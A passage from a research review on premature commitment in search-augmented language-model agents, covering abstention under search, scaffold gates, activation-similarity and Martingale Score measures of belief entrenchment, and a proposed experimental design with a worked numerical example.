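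More searching can also make an agent more likely to answer a question that has no answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested this with 1,188 questions. Half were unanswerable as written, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could refer to the country or the American state. Nine mostly older models answered with no tools, then with up to ten searches. Search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable ones, the average rate of correctly declining to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%, while the other eight lost about 2.5 points on average.

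The type of evidence made a much larger difference. Six models abstained 89% to 99% of the time when all the relevant documents indicated that the question had no answer, and 16% to 20% of the time when all of them seemed to support one. Documents indicating that a question had no answer were rare, since people mostly write about what is known. Requiring a supporting source before an agent answers could therefore make matters worse, because a misleading page would meet the requirement. Telling the models that they could abstain raised appropriate abstention from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points.

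The search tool also affects which evidence an agent considers. Before opening a page, the agent typically sees a ranked list of titles, addresses and snippets, and uses it to decide whether to answer, search again or read further. A long snippet may contain everything the agent needs, while a short one may leave out the sentence that contradicts the agent's guess. Xiao and Yu found that swapping two search results changed many of the final answers. A gate therefore needs a rule on whether snippets count as evidence. Counting them lets an agent pass without seeing the context, but excluding them makes it open pages even when the snippet was enough.

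### Openness or paperwork

Ríos-García and colleagues traced 1.5% of explained variance to the scaffold, but neither of their scaffolds could block an action, so the result doesn't show that scaffolds in general can do little about premature commitment. ECLoop, which can block actions, improved results by 4.8 to 11.8 points with the same models, prompts and tools. Even without its gate, GPT-5-mini's solve rate was 15.8 points higher in one scaffold than in another, while MiniMax M2.5's was only one point higher. How much a scaffold matters evidently depends on the model and the task.

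A different scaffold may also replace one failure with another. When Lin and colleagues moved GLM-5.2 from its usual scaffold to a standard ReAct one, the share of single-action cases it failed by acting too early fell from 66% to 29%, but the share it failed by never acting rose from 1% to 37%.

An agent can become more accurate by getting better information, so higher accuracy doesn't establish that it has become more willing to change its mind. None of the tests of ECLoop, HypoSearch and the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol measured how often the agent gave up a planted wrong answer.

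Experiments by Lin's team indirectly suggest that a gate requiring agents to obtain evidence before acting would prevent some mistakes. When the team altered a record in 22 cases so that it ruled out the planned action, the probability that agents acted fell by 54.5 to 70.0 percentage points. When the decisive record was unavailable, however, agents still acted in about half the runs. In 65 of those 66 runs, they had called the tool that normally returns the record, although some of these calls may have come after the action. A gate that only checks for the call could let such actions through, while one that checks for the record would stop them. Warning the agents that missing evidence doesn't imply safety made no detectable difference.

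ECLoop requires a recognised failure in the program's output as proof that the agent has reproduced a fault, but to prove that it has inspected a function, the agent only has to display the code. An agent that has already made up its mind can do this as a formality. A stricter condition could require the agent to predict what it will find and state which result would change its plan. The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol already stores a prediction with each hypothesis, but the agent itself judges whether the result agrees. An independent judge would make it harder for the agent to explain away an unwelcome result, although the agent could still protect its answer by predicting only what it was sure to find.

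## Measuring how often it happens

To find out whether a gate or a new reward makes an agent more open to evidence, a developer needs to know how often the agent settles on an answer too early, both before and after the change. Researchers have published several rates that seem to measure this, but each counts a different event.

### Rates that count different things

| What the researchers counted | Out of | Result |
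|---|---|---|
| Early tool decisions, read by a probe, that matched the decision at the end of the reasoning (Esakkiraja and colleagues) | Requests | More than 80% |
| Queries whose key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning (*LiveBrowseComp*) | Queries | More than half |
| Logs with at least one result that the agent never used (Ríos-García and colleagues) | Logs | 68% |
| Citations that moved to a document with planted words (Khan and Bhuyan, base model) | Claims | 3% to 15% |
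| Answers to questions with no correct option (Handler and colleagues, MedQA) | Exam questions | 55% to 81% |

An average of these rates would be meaningless because they count different units. A run with 12 queries and 5 cited claims adds 12 cases to a count of queries, 5 to a count of citations, and only one to a count of logs, so long runs dominate some rates and not others. The models and tasks also differ from row to row.

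Multiplying the rates doesn't work either. If 50 of 100 runs rely on queries from memory and 68 leave a result unused, anywhere from 18 to 50 runs could do both. To find the true number, we would have to follow the same runs through every stage. Some of these events are also harmless, since a query from memory can be a good test of a guess. None of the rows shows that a run met all three conditions for premature commitment: the agent held an answer, that answer affected how it sought or weighed evidence, and its final answer responded too little to the evidence.

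### Similar activations across repeated runs

Mehta and Datta tried to measure settling directly by comparing a model's activations at the same step of repeated runs. They call this representational commitment, and calculate it as the average cosine similarity over all pairs of runs:

similarity = average of (hᵢ · hⱼ) / (|hᵢ| |hⱼ|)

Here hᵢ is the activation at the last token the model writes in that step of run i. Ten runs give 45 pairs, and a similarity of 1 means all the activations point the same way.

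They compared this similarity with how much the runs varied in length, measured as the standard deviation of the number of steps divided by the mean. Two runs of 12 and 13 steps give a variation of 0.04, and two runs of 5 and 25 steps give 0.67. Across 94 HotpotQA questions, similarity at the fourth step correlated at −0.35 with this variation, so questions with more similar activations tended to have runs of more consistent length. The relationship is modest, as similarity accounts for about 12% of the variance in this measure between questions.

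Mehta and Datta found the result by scanning 55 combinations of step and layer. Scanning that many makes a chance finding more likely, but the result remained significant after a correction for 55 tests. The correlation was also negative in two other models, at −0.65 for Qwen-2.5-72B and −0.36 for Phi-3-Medium. It was −0.83 when they ran the original Llama model on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several unstated steps.

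Shared evidence explains much of this. Two runs that have read the same page will have similar activations and will probably continue in similar ways. Overlap in the text retrieved by the third step predicted steady behaviour better than activations did, with a correlation of −0.63. After Mehta and Datta accounted for this overlap, the correlation for activations was 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correlation for activations was also near zero on hard questions (−0.02), compared with −0.57 on easy ones.

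An observer also can't tell from convergence whether the agent is wrong, since similarity was about as high on questions the agent consistently got wrong as on those it got right. That comparison counted 21 questions as consistently wrong, apparently using a strict match with the reference answer. In a later experiment on 100 HotpotQA questions with looser matching, the standard agent was consistently wrong on only 4, so it may have answered some of the 21 correctly in different words.

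Similarity also did not predict whether the ten runs gave the same answer (correlation −0.13), so it is a poor measure of whether an agent has settled on an answer. An observer would also need to know that the agent had passed over evidence that should have changed its path before calling the settling premature. Mehta and Datta acknowledge that their experiments never observe this.

The later experiment showed that text alone can raise the similarity. At the third step, the researchers added an instruction to commit to a strategy, filler of the same length, or nothing.

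| Added text | Similarity at step 4 | Variation in run length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.922 | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Filler | 0.979 | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Instruction to commit | 0.995 | 0.095 | 90.8% |

The filler made activations more similar but did not make the runs more consistent. The instruction to commit reduced variation by 28% compared with the filler, but its advantage over the standard agent was not statistically significant after correction. The agent still gave wrong answers to all 4 questions that it had consistently answered wrong.

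The measure may still help developers decide which questions to give extra runs. Using three partial runs per question, a monitor could identify the questions with more variable behaviour at an average AUC of 0.81. To separate the effect of evidence from that of the model's own processing, Mehta and Datta propose replaying the same documents in every run while letting the reasoning vary.

### Predicting how a belief will change

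Another approach is to look for a pattern in how beliefs change. Suppose again that an agent is 80% sure of its answer and runs a check that is right 90% of the time. The check will contradict its answer 26% of the time, lowering its belief to about 31%, and support it 74% of the time, raising its belief to about 97%. Weighted by how often they occur, these outcomes average to the original 80%. The agent can expect its belief to move, but not to rise or fall on average. If it did expect that, it should already have changed its belief.

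Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use it to test reasoning with a regression across many questions:

Δb = β₀ + β₁ × b + ε

Here b is the model's belief before a reasoning step, as a probability, Δb is the change in that belief and ε is whatever the line doesn't explain. The Martingale Score, M, is the estimated slope β₁:

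M = covariance(Δb, b) / variance(b)

If the expected change is zero at every starting belief, the covariance is zero and so is M. A positive score means high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.8 rises by 0.05 more per step than one that starts at 0.3. A negative score means beliefs tend to drift back towards the middle, as they would if a model overreacted to each new piece of information.

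The researchers tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models forecast events, judged opinions from a forum where people invite others to change their minds, and predicted whether a conference would accept a paper. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and system prompt had a positive score. The average scores per step were 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for opinions. If a score of 0.037 held for ten steps, a gap of 30 points between two beliefs would grow to about 43.

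Telling the models to think critically made little difference. Their average score was 0.072, compared with 0.075 with no system prompt. When two copies of a model debated each other, no forecasting score was detectably different from zero. In forecasting, combinations with scores further from zero tended to make less accurate predictions. He and colleagues didn't establish this link for paper decisions, and they attribute that to the randomness of peer review.

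One assumption behind the score is that the model's first beliefs are well calibrated. Suppose a model initially gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 on 100 questions where the answer is "yes" 90% of the time, and 0.3 on another 100 where it is "yes" 10% of the time. It then reads decisive evidence and becomes certain of the right answer every time. Its average belief rises from 0.7 to 0.9 in the first group and falls from 0.3 to 0.1 in the second, so M = (0.2 + 0.2) / (0.7 − 0.3) = 1. This model followed the evidence perfectly, but its score is far higher than any in the study because its first beliefs were too cautious.

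It's also unclear whose beliefs the score measures. A separate model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and gave a probability after each step. It was prompted to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so a positive score could partly reflect one-sided reasoning persuading that model. Other language models and two people gave ratings that correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.72 to 0.88, but they could have been persuaded in the same way.

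Random error in the ratings pushes the score in the other direction. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, point out that a rating that is too high by chance inflates the starting belief and makes the next change look smaller. If the true beliefs have variance V and the errors have variance σ², a perfectly rational agent gets a score of

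M = −σ² / (V + σ²)

For example, if true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.20 and the errors one of 0.05, the score is about −0.06. That is larger in size than the average score for forecasting. Akke and colleagues correct for this by using the belief from one step earlier, whose error doesn't affect the latest change:

corrected M = covariance(Δbₜ, bₜ₋₁) / covariance(bₜ, bₜ₋₁)

The correction moved a simulated rational agent's score from −0.035 to 0.002. It assumes that errors at different steps are independent. The judge used by He and colleagues rated all the steps in one response, so its errors may be related. If they were independent, the published scores would be too low.

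Akke and colleagues then applied the corrected score to five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as they chose batches of experiments and received the results. The scores were negative, meaning the models changed their beliefs too much in response to new data. Yet they still searched too narrowly, choosing experiments close to ones they had already seen even when their stated plan was to explore.

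The two studies don't contradict each other, because He and colleagues tested only reasoning within the model, without new evidence from a search. They left searching to later work, partly because a search might return the answer itself. In either setting, the score measures an average tendency rather than the number of premature commitments, so a model that entrenches on some questions and overreacts on others could score close to zero.

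### A test of all three conditions

A study could get a direct count by combining methods that researchers have mostly used separately:

1. Ask the model each question ten times without tools, in separate sessions, and let it say that it doesn't know. Treat an answer as held if it appears at least eight times.
2. Choose a plausible rival to each held answer, and alter every relevant document in the collection so that the documents support the rival.
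3. Let the agent search this collection. Log its queries, the documents and snippets that surface, the documents it opens, the text that enters its context, the reason the run ended and the final answer.
4. In a new session with no search tool, give the model the same altered documents directly and record its answer.

The threshold of eight is arbitrary, and a study should check whether another threshold changes the result. *Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) instead asked each question once in free form and once as multiple choice, and kept only the questions where the two answers agreed. Pagadala and colleagues took a single closed-book answer to each question in their main experiment, so many of the answers may have been loose guesses. Three of their models dropped nearly all of those answers when they were given the right one, but firmly held answers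 might be harder to change.

The third step follows Xiao and Yu, but a study should also record what the snippets contain. Their snippets were nine words long and often included a candidate's name, so an agent that never opened a document might still have seen part of its evidence.

The fourth step removes the search tool because an agent may keep searching even when it has what it needs. When Pagadala and colleagues gave Nemotron the decisive passages but left its search tool on, it answered correctly in 21 of 52 runs. Given the same passages and questions outside the search experiment, it answered correctly 93 times out of 104. Part of the gap came from the scorer, which rejected 23 of Nemotron's answers across all the search conditions because the answer line was in bold type.

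### A worked example

Suppose a study starts with 1,000 questions and the model already holds a stable answer to 400 of them. In the search runs, the agent keeps that answer on 120 of the 400 questions despite the altered documents. It switches to the rival answer on the other 280, always after opening a document that supports the rival.

| Where the run failed | Runs | Per held answer (of 400) | Per question (of 1,000) | Among runs that reached this stage |
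|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-evidence never surfaced | 50 | 12.5% | 5% | 50 of 400, or 12.5% |
| It surfaced, but the agent didn't open it | 30 | 7.5% | 3% | 30 of 350, or 8.6% |
| The agent read it and overruled it | 40 | 10% | 4% | 40 of 320, or 12.5% |
| Total | 120 | 30% | 12% | |

The agent therefore keeps 30% of its 400 held answers (95% interval about 26% to 35%), or 12% of all questions. The rates in the last column account for the whole loss, since the chance of getting past all three stages is 0.875 × 0.914 × 0.875, or 70%.

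The study should report both overall rates because they can differ widely. On questions about recent events, the same model might hold an answer to only 50 of 1,000. If it still kept 30% of those answers, the rate per question would fall from 12% to 1.5%, even though the agent was no more open to evidence.

Now suppose the model receives the altered documents directly and keeps the answer it already held on 60 of the 400 questions. These results can be compared with those from the search runs.

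| What happened in the search run | Questions | Kept the held answer when given the documents |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never read counter-evidence | 80 | 15 |
| It read counter-evidence and overruled it | 40 | 36 |
| It switched to the rival | 280 | 9 |
| Total | 400 | 60 |

Supplying the documents halves the rate, from 30% to 15%. In 65 of the 80 runs where the agent never read the counter-evidence, reading it would probably have changed the answer, so a better search could fix those cases. In the other 15, a better search would only have moved the failure to a later stage. The 36 answers that stayed the same both times suggest that the agent gives the evidence little weight, because it had no long search history in which to lose track of the documents. The few cases that went the other way could be chance, so the study should run each question several times.

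These counts still don't establish that the held answer caused the agent to miss anything, because agents also miss documents for other reasons. In Xiao and Yu's 200 runs with a wrong name in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna failed to surface counter-evidence in 159. It also failed in 48 runs without the wrong name, so the name accounts for only about 111 of the failures.

A study of remembered answers needs a similar baseline. Researchers could ask the same questions with invented names throughout, so that the model has no answer to remember. Suppose the agent fails to read the counter-evidence on 80 questions with the real names and on 30 with the invented ones. If remembering an answer never helps the agent find evidence against it, then remembering the answer caused 50 of the 80 failures.

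At least 35 of those 50 must be among the 65 where reading the documents would have changed the answer, because both groups come from the same 80 questions. The number of premature commitments could therefore be as low as 35, if the agent was always justified in overruling the evidence, or as high as 90 (the 50 missed documents plus the 40 overruled ones), if it never was. That is about 9% to 23% of held answers, below the 30% that a simple count of unchanged answers gives.

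The 600 questions without a held answer would make a poor baseline because they may differ in difficulty from the others. Sun and colleagues had this problem when they compared two sets of GAIA questions. An agent built on Qwen3.5-9B scored 63.6% on questions where a model held a confident wrong belief and 31.9% on other questions. A wrong belief is unlikely to have doubled the agent's accuracy, so the two sets probably differed in difficulty.

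### What could distort the result

Asking an agent for an initial guess may create the commitment the study is meant to measure. The model that Kumaran and colleagues tested kept its first answer more often when it could see that answer than when the answer was hidden, and it never changed a visible answer when the advice was neutral or agreed with it. The closed-book answers must therefore stay out of the agent's context.

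The response format might have a similar effect. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports tests on a question where the model should recommend driving but usually recommends walking. The model answered wrongly in 36 of 40 responses when the prompt only assigned it a role, and in all 40 when the format required it to fill in an "Action" field early, a difference small enough to be chance. When the model is asked also matters. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) describes a method that asks for the model's own answer when the retrieved text is already in its context, and notes that this answer isn't context-free.

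Some of the 40 decisions to overrule the evidence may be rational. To judge them, the researchers need to know how often stable answers are right, which they can check against the original documents. For example, the altered documents might be 20 times as likely to exist when the stable answer is wrong than when it is right. By Bayes' rule, the agent should then switch if 90% of stable answers are right, but keep its answer if 99% are.

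A model's own confidence may be a poor guide to how often it settles on an answer before gathering evidence. Kumaran and colleagues had to divide Gemma 3 12B's raw scores by 3.3 before its probabilities matched its accuracy. This correction lowers the confidence implied by a difference of 6.6 between two options' scores from 99.9% to about 88%.

Researchers could also vary the strength of the evidence by supplying one, two or three independent documents. An agent with a justified strong prior should change its answer at some point, while one that can't revise its answer will keep it however many it reads. The wording of the question matters too. If it asks what is true, an agent that knows the right answer has good reason to distrust altered documents. If it asks what the documents report, the agent should follow them, but the study then mainly tests whether it follows instructions.

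Altered documents may also look false. *BlindToChange* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models preferred a memorised answer after researchers had swapped the name in a passage. In a later study that used real corrective documents, models failed less often to update their answers. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), models that relied on search accepted about 97% of the most plausible fabricated claims and about 70% of the least plausible. Researchers could have people who don't know the answers rate the altered documents, then discard any that the raters find suspicious.

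Another solution is to leave the documents unaltered and use only the questions where the held answer is wrong, as Pagadala and colleagues did. This avoids both the suspicious documents and the problem of an agent that knows the truth, but it leaves far fewer questions. If 90% of the 400 held answers are right, only 40 questions remain, and the 95% interval around a rate of 30% would run from about 18% to 45%.

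With closed models, researchers can't inspect the activations to check whether the model already represents an answer when it writes its first query. They can only infer this from its closed-book replies, and an answer the model gives when asked directly may not affect its search. The runs with invented names offer a partial check that works on any model. If the agent writes the same kinds of queries and opens the same documents with real and invented names, its remembered answers probably aren't directing the search. On an open model, researchers could also test whether a probe applied before the first query identifies the runs in which the agent later ignores the evidence.
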